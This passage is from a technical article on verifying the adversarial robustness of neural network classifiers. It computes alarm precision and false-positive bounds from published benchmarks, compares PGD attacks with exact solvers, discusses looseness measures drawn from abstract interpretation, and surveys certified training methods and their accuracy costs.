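MNIST has 10,000 test images. For the robust network, 9,418 of them have certificates, 411 are misclassified either unmodified or under attack, and 171 are undecided. The 582 images without certificates count as alarms, and at least 411 of these alarms (70.6%) are correct. If all the undecided images are robust, the verifier failed to certify 171 of 9,589 robust images, or 1.8%.

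For SVHN, the paper's table gives a bound of 40.67% and a PGD error of 33.74%, but its text gives 42.09% and 34.52%. Using the text's figures changes the results only slightly, putting alarm precision at 82.0% or more and the false-positive rate at 11.6% or less.

Misclassified images account for much of the alarm precision. Of the 411 MNIST images in *A*, the network gets 180 wrong without any attack, and no verifier could have certified those. Excluding them leaves 402 alarms, of which 231 (57%) are known to be correct. The false-positive rate stays the same because it only concerns robust images.

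### Why alarm precision alone misleads

On MNIST, the ordinary network has a higher guaranteed alarm precision than the robust one, 81.7% against 70.6%, even though the verifier certified none of the ordinary network's 10,000 images. PGD broke most of those images, so most of the alarms were correct. But when nothing is certified, alarm precision is the share of inputs that are not robust, and a program that raised an alarm on every image without analyzing the network would have done equally well.

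Up to 1,832 of the images may be robust. If at least one is, the false-positive rate is 100%, because the verifier fails to certify any of the robust images.

A low false-positive rate does not guarantee a useful model either. Wong and Kolter also trained a small network on HAR at a range of radii. At a radius of 1, its clean error, its error under a simple attack and its error bound were all 81.80%. This leaves no undecided inputs, so alarm precision is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero. But the network misclassifies about four in five inputs, and it may give the same answer to every input, which would explain why the three figures are identical.

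### Six models from 2026

The same calculation works for the six image classifiers that took α,β-CROWN a long time to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for 10,000 test images per model in their competition report. "Wide" marks a version of the network with wider layers. The last two columns are again calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset, radius and network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Alarm precision, at least | False-positive rate, at most |
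|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 80.6% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 63.9% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 97.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 98.0% | 3.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 96.7% | 7.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 94.4% | 12.4% |

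These rates assume that the timeouts are the only undecided images. The competition report supports this, since it sorts the images into three bands of running time plus a group of timeouts and mentions no other outcome. But it doesn't explicitly rule out crashes or answers of "unknown", which would make the true upper limits on the false-positive rate somewhat higher.

Subtraction also shows why each image lacks a certificate:

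| CIFAR-10 model | Misclassified without an attack | Successfully attacked | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.46% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| 2/255, wide | 14.63% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | 42.81% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| 8/255, wide | 42.26% | 21.82% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the low certified accuracy comes mainly from the models. The narrower network misclassifies 43% of the unaltered images, and known attacks make it misclassify another 20%. Even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy only from 35.49% to 36.83%. The verifier may still contribute indirectly, because these models were trained to be easy to verify, and such training tends to lower clean accuracy.

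The wide network at 2/255, by contrast, has more undecided images than successfully attacked ones. A perfect verifier might certify as many as 74.61% of the images instead of 60.28%. The narrower network has a higher certified accuracy but can be robust on at most 72.62% of the images, so either network could be the more robust one.

### Attacks that miss

These upper limits count every undecided input as a false positive. Some undecided inputs have a harmful change that the attack failed to find, so the alarms on them are correct. Separating false alarms from correct ones requires a method that can determine whether each input has a harmful change.

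*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used a mixed-integer solver on several MNIST networks to find, for every test image, either a change that causes a misclassification or a proof of robustness. For the robust MNIST model from Wong and Kolter's paper, the exact adversarial error at a radius of 0.1 was 4.38%, between the PGD error of 4.11% and the certified upper bound of 5.82%.

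The 171 undecided images therefore consist of 27 vulnerable images that PGD missed and 144 false positives. Alarm precision is then 75.3%, above the guaranteed minimum of 70.6%, and the false-positive rate is 1.5%, below the maximum of 1.8%. The two counts may be off by a few images, because Tjeng and colleagues list the model's clean error as 1.89%, while the original paper lists 1.80%.

They also tested networks of the same design trained for larger radii. In the table below, the "gap" is the difference between the PGD error and the certified bound, and the last three columns are calculated from the published errors.

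| Radius | PGD error | Exact error | Certified bound | Share of the gap due to missed attacks | Highest possible false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% | 38.3% | 26.5% |

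PGD missed more harmful changes as the radius grew. Among images that the network classified correctly but that had a harmful change within the radius, PGD failed to find one for 11% at a radius of 0.1 and 43% at 0.4. At 0.4, counting every image that was neither certified nor successfully attacked as a false positive would give a rate of 38%, but the true rate was 26%.

Tjeng and colleagues explain why PGD misses some harmful changes. PGD starts from a random point within the radius and follows the gradient, so it succeeds only if that starting point leads to a harmful change. The farther the nearest harmful change is from the original image, the fewer starting points lead to one. In their tests with one random start per image, the success rate fell sharply as this distance approached the radius.

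More starting points should help, but they don't remove the weakness. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that many images have their nearest harmful change just inside the radius. The network would look robust under PGD without being so. In a comparison of attacks and certificates, many of its inputs would be undecided, and the verifier would be wrongly blamed for them.

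Missed attacks also accounted for part of the gap on CIFAR-10, although the solver ran out of time on a few images there. For a network trained for a radius of 2/255, between 30% and 37% of the gap came from missed attacks. For another, at 8/255, the gap was only two percentage points, and between 38% and 54% of it came from missed attacks.

### Closing the gap from the other side

A tighter verifier can also settle undecided inputs by proving that they are robust. Maleki and colleagues give an extreme example from a digit classifier trained with a semidefinite method. At a radius of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's linear verifier certified 42% of the images and PGD broke 10%, which left 48% undecided. From these figures alone, the linear verifier's false-positive rate could be anything up to 53%.

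The semidefinite verifier then raised the certified share to 88%, so 46 of the 48 percentage points were false positives of the linear verifier, and its false-positive rate was at least 52%. The linear verifier caused almost the whole gap here, whereas missed attacks made up 42% of the gap in Tjeng and colleagues' network at a radius of 0.4. Little can therefore be inferred about a gap's causes from its size. The sample was apparently only about 50 images, though, so the remaining two percentage points may be a single image.

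Pooling two verifiers' certificates can help even when one verifier certifies more images overall. On another MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' solver certified about 6,900 images and reached its time limit on 1,645. An earlier semidefinite verifier certified only about 6,500, but these included 372 of the 1,645. Adding those 372 certificates lowers the highest possible false-positive rate from 19.2% to 14.9%.

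The choice of software also affects the number of undecided inputs. Tjeng and colleagues used the same method to check Wong and Kolter's MNIST model with three optimisation programs. Gurobi, a commercial program, settled every image. Two free programs, Cbc and GLPK, left 52 and 380 images undecided, respectively. With GLPK, the exact method found harmful changes for fewer images than PGD did.

### What stronger attacks change

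Each additional successful attack moves one input from *U* to *A*. This raises the guaranteed alarm precision and lowers the highest possible false-positive rate, but certified accuracy stays the same.

How much a stronger attack matters depends on the model. Wong and Kolter tried both PGD and the fast gradient sign method, which takes only a single step. On their robust MNIST network, the single-step attack produced an error of 3.93% and PGD produced 4.11%, so the stronger attack hardly changed the limits. On the ordinary network, the error rose from 50.01% with the single-step attack to 81.68% with PGD. Using only the single-step attack there could have guaranteed an alarm precision of just 50%.

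The 2026 competition gives a more recent comparison, because its tools searched for harmful inputs in different ways. SuperSimple relies on a plain PGD attack. NNV, an academic tool, starts with what its developers call a "simulation-guided search" over a fixed number of samples. The table, with figures from Ladner and colleagues, shows how many counterexamples each of these two tools found and the most that any single tool found.

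| Benchmark | Problems | Most found by any tool | SuperSimple | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six models above | 60 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 12 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 39 | 35 | 10 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 29 | 29 | 17 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 645 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 47 | 38 | 47 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 45 | 0 | – |

On the image, malware and sentence classifiers, plain PGD found nearly all the counterexamples that any tool found. NNV's approach did well on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, and the sentence classifiers, which have 30, but poorly on images with thousands of pixel values. Sampling alone may not explain its success on the small networks, since NNV can also analyse such networks exactly.

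This is encouraging for PGD, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the table omits any counterexample that every tool missed. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers also chose which problems with adversarial examples to keep, so an attack had probably already found many of those examples.

The comparison can go badly wrong on SoundnessBench, where some problems contain deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple proved 11 of the 60 properties and found no counterexamples, which left 49 undecided. By the formulas above, its alarm precision could have been as low as zero and its false-positive rate as high as 82%.

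α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the properties and found counterexamples to 45, while its answer to the last one was counted as incorrect. If its other answers are right, at least 45 of SuperSimple's 49 alarms were correct, for an alarm precision of at least 92%. SuperSimple missed only three or four properties that were true, so its false-positive rate was between 21% and 27%. Almost the whole gap came from the attack. These problems were artificial and deliberately hard to attack, so they show what can happen and not what is typical.

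A more thorough attack may miss far fewer non-robust images. For a benchmark on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, the designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. They removed every image that PGD successfully attacked and every image that a fast verifier could certify, then kept 200 of the rest. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200, and α,β-CROWN certified 123. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. If those proofs are correct, PGD missed no counterexamples for these images. But ACT had ten results in the competition marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, so its proofs are weaker evidence than α,β-CROWN's.

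For the six models from 2026, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each undecided image, and its branch and bound can find harmful changes that PGD misses. Tjeng and colleagues measured the share of attacks that PGD alone missed, so their figures don't apply to these images. At 8/255, fewer than 140 images per model are undecided, so it hardly matters how many of them can be attacked. For the wide model at 2/255, nobody has yet settled how many of the 1,433 undecided images can be attacked, so the verifier's false-positive rate could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 19%.

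## Measuring how loose an analysis is

The limits above depend on the attack, the test images, the model and the verifier. To isolate the verifier, researchers can measure how many impossible outputs the over-approximation includes, or how far its bound lies below the true margin. Maleki and Adibi note that few papers compare verifiers this way. Most report certified accuracy, which depends on both the model's robustness and the verifier's tightness. Measuring looseness avoids this problem, but a looser analysis does not always raise more false alarms.

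### Abstract interpretation and completeness

Much of the theory comes from abstract interpretation, a framework for program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The values a program's variables can actually take are called concrete values. An analysis replaces each set of them with a simpler description from a fixed family, called the abstract domain. If the domain consists of intervals, the best abstraction of {2, 4} is [2, 4], the smallest interval that contains both numbers. This interval also contains 3, which is not in {2, 4}.

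That one extra number can grow into a large error, as Campion, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi (2022), in *On the Properties of Partial Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, show with a short program:

```
while x > 1: x = x - 2
if x = 1: x = 10
if x = 2: x = 100
```

If *x* starts at 2 or 4, it always ends at 0. An interval analysis that starts from [2, 4] must also include 3, which the loop turns into 1, so the interval after the loop is [0, 1]. The next line turns 1 into 10, and the smallest interval containing 0 and 10 is [0, 10]. That interval contains 2, so the analysis must also allow for the last line, and the final interval is [0, 100].

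The last step was avoidable. Running the program on 2, 3 and 4 gives only 0 and 10, so [0, 10] is the best result an interval analysis can reach from [2, 4]. The domain therefore accounts for the first ten spurious values, and analysing the program one line at a time adds the other 90.

An analysis is complete for a given program and input if its result is the best abstraction of the true result, which here would be [0, 0]. ("Complete" means something different in "complete verifier".) A complete analysis raises no false alarms about properties that the domain can express. In the example, *x* is at most 5 when the program ends, but neither [0, 10] nor [0, 100] is enough to prove it.

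In *A Formal Framework to Measure the Incompleteness of Abstract Interpretations*, Campion, Urban and colleagues call this property backward-completeness. They distinguish it from forward-completeness, which requires the result to contain exactly the values the program can produce from the abstract input. No interval analysis is forward-complete here, because any interval that contains 0 and 10 also contains the values between them.

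What the domain can express also matters for classifiers. Robustness requires the correct class to score higher than the wrong one, and separate intervals for the two scores cannot express that relation. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the interval verifier raised a false alarm even though both score ranges were as tight as possible. Intervals are enough if they cover the differences between scores. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that an input is robust exactly when the tightest intervals for those differences all lie on the correct side of zero.

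### Counting spurious states

When a program has finitely many possible states, a computer can count the spurious ones. Zheng and Yao (2026) do this in *Analyzing the Analyzers* with model counting, which computes how many assignments of values satisfy a logical formula. One formula describes the states the program can reach, and another describes the states the abstraction allows. Zheng and Yao call a state that satisfies only the second formula a false positive. "Spurious state" is a clearer name, since a false positive in robustness certification is a verdict on a whole input.

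Their example has two positive whole numbers, *x* and *y*, whose product is at most 6. There are 14 such pairs. The best interval abstraction lets each number range from 1 to 6, which allows 36 pairs, 22 of them spurious. Octagons, a domain that also limits the sums and differences of two variables, leave 13 spurious pairs.

In ordinary arithmetic, octagons would leave only 7, because the limit *x* + *y* ≤ 7 keeps 21 of the 36 pairs. But Zheng and Yao use three-bit numbers, where sums wrap around to 0 at 8. A sum of 10 becomes 2, so the six pairs that add up to 10, 11 or 12 stay in the abstraction.

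Zheng and Yao define precision as the fraction of states in the abstraction that are real. In this example, it is 39% for intervals and 52% for octagons. Across the 2,006 formulas they tested from two program analysers, intervals averaged 76.1% and octagons 77.2%, although octagons took about 12 times as long on average. A domain that records which bits are certain to be 0 or 1 did better, at 85.7%.

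These figures may be optimistic. Zheng and Yao left out 1,094 of their original 3,100 formulas, mostly because counting took too long. They also measured the best abstraction in each domain, whereas a real analysis that works line by line may lose more precision.

The count does not take into account where the spurious states are. Consider some properties that hold for all 14 real pairs:

| Property | Intervals (22 spurious pairs) | Octagons (13 spurious pairs) |
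|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* are both at most 6 | Proved | Proved |
| *x* and *y* never add up to 8 | False alarm | Proved |
| *x* and *y* are never both 6 | False alarm | False alarm |

None of the 22 spurious pairs prevents the proof of the first property, but (6, 6) alone prevents the proof of the last. Octagons remove nine spurious pairs, but not (6, 6).

### Distances and tolerances

Counting is one way to define a distance between two abstract elements. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) describes several others. Its size distance between [0, 0] and [0, 10] is 10, because the second interval contains ten more whole numbers. (The 2022 paper with the short program gives 9, which appears to be a mistake.) Size is less useful in a domain that records only signs, where going from "positive" to "non-zero" adds infinitely many numbers. For such domains,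 Campion and colleagues count steps in the domain's ordering, and this change is one step.

Under a sensible distance, a looser result should never be closer to the truth than a tighter one. Casso, Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Abstract Distances in Logic Programs*, therefore require distances to preserve order. If *a* lies inside *b* and *b* lies inside *c*, the distances from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* must each be no greater than the distance from *a* to *c*.

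An engineer can use a distance to set a tolerance for imprecision. *Partial (In)Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* (Campion, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi, 2022) introduced partial completeness, which allows an analysis to be imprecise up to a fixed bound ε. Here ε is a tolerance on the result, not a perturbation radius. Partial completeness with a tolerance of zero is equivalent to ordinary completeness, provided the distance is zero only between identical elements.

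Campion, Urban and colleagues give an example with a tolerance of 20%. In their program, *x* climbs from 0 to 10 while *y* climbs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0. The smallest rectangle around the true values has an area of 10 × 5 = 50. An analysis with polyhedra, which can use any linear inequality, allows *y* to fall to −1, so its rectangle has an area of 60, which is 20% too large and just within the tolerance. An analysis with octagons allows *y* to range from −1 to 7, so its rectangle has an area of 80, which is 60% too large and exceeds the tolerance.

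Passing does not guarantee useful verdicts. The following properties are all true of the program, and the verdicts follow from the ranges above:

| Property | Polyhedra (20% too large) | Octagons (60% too large) |
|---|---|---|
| *y* is at most 8 | Proved | Proved |
| *y* is at most 6 | Proved | False alarm |
| *y* is at least 0 | False alarm | False alarm |

Partial completeness sets a tolerance on the distance between two abstract elements, though the papers describe it as allowing a bounded number of false alarms. One spurious value of *y* can cause any number of false alarms if many of a program's checks depend on it.

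For ordinary programs, even confirming that an analysis stays within the tolerance is hard. The 2022 short paper proves that interval analysis exceeds any given tolerance on some program, and that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the analysis stays within it. Partial guarantees are still possible. The original work on partial completeness includes a proof system for bounding the accumulated error. The 2026 paper covers programs whose outputs change by at most *k* times as much as their inputs, with both changes measured as distances between abstract properties. For these programs, under mild conditions, the best analysis in the domain adds at most *k* times the imprecision already in its description of the input.

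The common image classifiers avoid the undecidability, because they have a fixed number of layers and no open-ended loops.

### Gaps, ratios and radii for neural networks

An input is robust if its worst-case margin is positive, so the simplest measure of looseness is the gap between the true worst-case margin and the verifier's lower bound on it. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the true margin is 0.3 but interval analysis gives a bound of −0.6. The gap is 0.9, and the result is a false positive because the bound is negative even though the input is robust.

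Gaps are hard to compare between models because they depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every weight and constant in a network's last layer doubles the margin, the bound and the gap, but changes no verdict.

Mao and colleagues avoid this with a ratio, which they call propagation tightness. It is the width of the best possible box around the outputs divided by the width of the box that layer-by-layer interval analysis computes. A value of 1 means that nothing is lost between layers, and a value near 0 means that the intervals are extremely loose. For two linear layers with weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and no ReLU between them, the ratio for each output is

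$$\tau = \frac{\text{row sum of } |W_2 W_1|}{\text{row sum of } |W_2|\,|W_1|}$$

The numerator adds the path weights before taking the absolute value, so opposite signs can cancel, while the denominator takes absolute values first. Suppose one input reaches one output by two paths, with weights that multiply to 3 and −2. The true effect is 3 − 2 = 1, but interval analysis gives 3 + 2 = 5, so the tightness is 0.2. If the second path had weight +2, both figures would be 5 and the tightness would be 1. Intervals are exact on every input box only if all nonzero paths from each input to each output have the same sign, which is the network version of completeness.

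Computing the best box is intractable for ReLU networks, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness for very small changes around an input, where every neuron stays on or stays off and the network behaves like a linear one. This makes the measure practical but less informative about a large radius, where many neurons can switch.

A computed output range is tight if it is close to the range of outputs the network can actually produce, so a narrow range can still be loose. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) compares the computed range with the outputs found by sampling. Training with a penalty on the width of the computed range eventually made it match the sampled range. Increasing the penalty further could narrow the range only by making the network's function flatter, which reduced its accuracy.

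Another measure is the largest radius at which the verifier can certify an input. In the two-neuron network, intervals certify any radius below 0.75 around *x* = 0, and linear bounds with the best slope certify any radius below 2. The true margin never falls below 0.5, so the input is robust at every radius.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radius, and the radius can be compared with the size of the smallest harmful change an attack finds. If a verifier certifies an image up to 1.2/255 and an attack finds a harmful change of size 1.8/255, the true limit is between the two. Finding the certified radius requires running the verifier several times per image. Repeatedly halving a range of 0 to 8/255 takes seven runs to locate the radius to within a sixteenth of one colour step.

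### How well looseness predicts verdicts

Since a robust input raises a false alarm only if its margin is no larger than the error in the bound, the same error can be harmless on one model and costly on another. In these invented cases, each model has 1,000 robust images and the error is the same on all of them:

| True margins of the robust images | Error in the bound | False positives |
|---|---|---|
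| Evenly spread from 5 to 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Evenly spread from 5 to 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 |

Making the bound eight times looser changes no verdicts on the first model, but an extra error of 0.05 eliminates 100 certificates on the second. In practice the error varies from image to image, and the number of false positives depends on how large it is on the images with small margins. Even the average gap and the full spread of margins therefore aren't enough to determine the number of false positives.

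Average bounds can hide whether individual images are certified. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) plots lower bounds on the margin, averaged over 20 images and all nine wrong classes. Raising eight of an image's nine bounds does not certify it if the ninth stays below zero, as it did for Maleki and Adibi's handwritten 8. But the 2026 paper also reports certified accuracy, which was 2–11.5% higher than with an earlier verifier, SDP-CROWN.

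*SDP-CROWN* (2025), the paper that introduced that verifier, also reports both kinds of result. It proves that, for a single layer of *n* ReLUs and an ℓ2 ball centred at zero, the method can tighten the bound by a factor of at most √*n*. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box, whose corners are √*n* times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. With 100 neurons, the bound can be up to ten times tighter. This factor doesn't determine how many images the method certifies. The paper measures that separately on 200 images, using PGD to estimate the highest certified accuracy any verifier could reach.

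Experiments in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) show that tighter bounds can raise verified accuracy but don't always do so. The method tightens bounds by accepting 99.99% confidence instead of certainty, so its results are not strictly sound certificates. Adding it to α,β-CROWN raised verified accuracy on two image benchmarks and left no problem undecided. On tllVerifyBench, the bounds were also tight, but verified accuracy stayed the same and the run took slightly longer. According to the paper, tighter bounds may not help if an attack has already settled the problem or if branch and bound quickly makes up for loose bounds.

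A loose verifier may also rank models in the wrong order. The rank correlations given earlier for MTL-IBP come from a wider comparison, by Kaulen and colleagues, of CROWN with complete verification. The table shows all the correlations, with the number of models in brackets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
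| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The average is 0.76, or 0.74 without one of the perfect scores. That score means little because it compares only two models, which can only be in the same order or the opposite one. All the samples are small and include only strong models.

At 8/255, complete verification adds less to CROWN's results, and CROWN is a good substitute for it when choosing among these models. At 2/255, CROWN's ranking of the models is less reliable.

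But CROWN can have many false positives even when the correlation is high. If it missed ten percentage points of certified accuracy on every model, the models' order would be unchanged and the correlation would be 1. The correlation falls only when the number of missed certificates differs enough between models to change their order.

### Choosing a measure

The gap is the most sensitive measure for comparing two verifiers on the same model, because it can reveal an improvement too small to change any verdict on a small test set. This comparison doesn't require the true margin, since the two bounds differ by the same amount as the gaps. The best bound to compare is each image's lowest over the wrong classes, because it decides the verdict. Model counting is more suitable for comparing abstract domains without reference to a particular property, at least where the states are few enough to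 count.

Neither measure is a good guide to which analysis to use during training. Training with loose intervals often produces higher certified robustness than training with tighter relaxations (Jovanović, 2021, *On the Paradox of Certified Training*). The result depends on how smoothly a relaxation's bounds change with the weights, as well as on how tight they are.

Engineers need measurements at intermediate steps to find where an analysis loses precision. Casso and colleagues compare whole analyses because comparing only the final results discards too much information. In the short program that should end at 0, the interval analysis has 1 spurious value after the loop, 10 after the next line and 100 at the end.

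The largest increase comes from the last line, but fixing that line alone would only bring the result back to [0, 10]. The underlying problem is that the intervals include 3. Tracking the lowest bit of *x* as well would show that *x* starts even and stays even in the loop. The only even number in [0, 1] is 0, so every later error would disappear. Based on their averages, Zheng and Yao suggest combining intervals with known bits in this way.

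A more reliable way to find the cause is to change one part of the analysis and rerun it. Zheng and Yao did this with octagons. Removing the limits on single variables cut average precision from 77.2% to 24.0%, whereas removing the limits on sums cut it only to 76.6%. The equivalent for a neural network is to tighten the analysis of one layer at a time and measure how much the final margin bound rises. Tighter analysis may not help most at the layer where the intervals widen most.

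For a model in use, the verdicts matter most, so the best measures are certified accuracy at the required radius and the limits on alarm precision and the false-positive rate. Certified radii add detail about individual alarms. Suppose an application requires a radius of 2/255 and two images both raise alarms, one with a certified radius of 1.9/255 and the other with 0.1/255. The first is already certified against changes almost as large as the application requires, and a slightly tighter verifier might certify it in full. If an attack on the second finds a harmful change of size 0.3/255, no verifier can correctly certify that image at 2/255 without a different model.

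## Training models to be verifiable, and the accuracy this costs

Better verifiers reduce false positives on a given model. Training can reduce them much further by producing a model whose robust inputs are easy to certify, but such models are less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. The two-neuron network described earlier has the margin

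$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$$

and interval analysis fails to certify it at *x* = 0 with a radius of 1. The same function can also come from two neurons placed one after the other instead of side by side:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\bigr) + 0.5$$

The two formulas agree for every *x*. In the second one, ReLU(−*x*) lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − ReLU(−*x*) does too, and the margin lies between 0.5 and 1.5. This interval bound is exact, and stays exact at any larger radius, because the rearranged network, unlike the side-by-side one, has no neurons whose changes cancel.

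Ordinary training does not favor the second arrangement, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs. Mirman, Baader and Vechev point out in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that only a small percentage of the images that withstand attack can be verified on an ordinarily trained network.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, makes the network more robust but barely easier to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with certifiably trained ones of the same design. The table reports certified accuracy on the first 500 test images because the adversarially trained networks take so long to verify.

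| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, the verifier's false-positive rate could be as high as 98% on the adversarially trained network. On the certifiably trained network, it is at most about 9%, calculated from the certified accuracy of 64.60% on the full test set. At this radius, certified training lowered accuracy under attack by less than 3 percentage points, but it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 7 points. At 8/255, it reduced clean accuracy by 23 points.

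### The training losses

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the right class *y* outscores every other class by a wide margin:

$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-(f_y(x) - f_i(x))}\Bigr)$$

Robust training should ideally minimise the largest loss within the radius, *L*\*. Computing that is as hard as finding the worst-case margin, so researchers bound it instead. The loss at an attacked input, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is a lower bound. Replacing each margin in the formula with a verifier's lower bound gives an upper bound, the verified loss:

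$$L_{\text{adv}} \le L^* \le L_{\text{ver}}$$

For the side-by-side network at a radius of 1, the true worst margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.5. If the attack finds the worst point, the attack loss is 0.47, while the verified loss is 0.97. Rearranging the neurons lowers the verified loss to 0.47 without changing any output. Certified training uses this difference in verified loss to steer the network away from cancelling weights.

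IBP training computes the verified loss with intervals. Starting with the full radius makes training unstable, so the radius grows from zero over many passes through the data. Meanwhile the loss shifts from clean images to the verified bound, as Kaulen and colleagues describe:

$$\kappa\, L + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{ver}}, \qquad \kappa \text{ falling from 1 to 0}$$

CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output. A second weight, β, gradually shifts the output bounds towards intervals as well as the radius grows.

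SABR computes interval bounds over only part of the permitted region. An attack finds a harmful or nearly harmful input, and SABR then places a smaller box, with half-width τε, inside the region and as close to that input as possible. In the side-by-side network, the worst point is *x* = −1. With τ = 1/2, the small box runs from −1 to 0, where the second neuron is always off. The interval bound there is exactly 0.5, compared with −0.5 over the full region.

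MTL-IBP keeps the full region and mixes the two losses:

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

With α = 1/2, the loss for the side-by-side network is 0.72.

SABR and MTL-IBP can underestimate the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still sound, because they come from a verifier that checks the trained network.

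Smoothness is one reason loose intervals often work better in training than tighter relaxations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite another in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*: training on intervals tightens the network's interval bounds, which other methods do not do.

### What α trades

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives training on interval bounds alone. Increasing α makes the network easier to verify but can lower its accuracy by restricting the functions it can learn. With a small α, the verifier may be unable to prove much about the network.

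Melis and colleagues measured this on Tiny ImageNet at a radius of 1/255. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network under attack. They tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Clean and attack accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network was becoming robust on more images, but then dropped sharply once the verifier could no longer prove robustness for many of them.

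The best setting therefore depends on the verifier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes a similar trade-off for CC-Dist, which also imitates a teacher but matches its internal features. Stronger imitation raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at 2/255. Certified accuracy peaked at weaker imitation with fast verifiers than with branch and bound. A team with enough compute for branch and bound can therefore train a more accurate model, but verifying it takes longer. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took an estimated 30 hours for CC-Dist, compared with 20 for the same method without a teacher.

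False positives may distort the comparison between these two methods, as they did for IBP and MTL-IBP. In Melis and colleagues' own tests at 2/255, AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.20% and an attack accuracy of 68.38%. CC-Dist had a lower certified accuracy (59.80%) but a higher attack accuracy (69.97%), so it may be robust on more images. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap in certified accuracy, and the original CC-Dist model reached 64.60%.

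### A fairer comparison of the methods

Most papers on certified training report one model per method, with whatever balance of clean and certified accuracy the researchers preferred. If one method is 2 points better on clean accuracy and another is 1 point better on certified accuracy, these results don't show which method is better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's Pareto front, which consists of the models that no other model from that method beats on one measure without being worse on the other.

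They searched for these models with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next. The search covered learning rates, training schedules, attack settings and weights such as α, τ and κ. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 trials each. CTBench, an earlier benchmark, used grid search with up to 250 trials. Fast incomplete verifiers guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked some of the best models with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. To avoid wasting trials on extreme models, they set minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

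The table compares CTBench's published results with models that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
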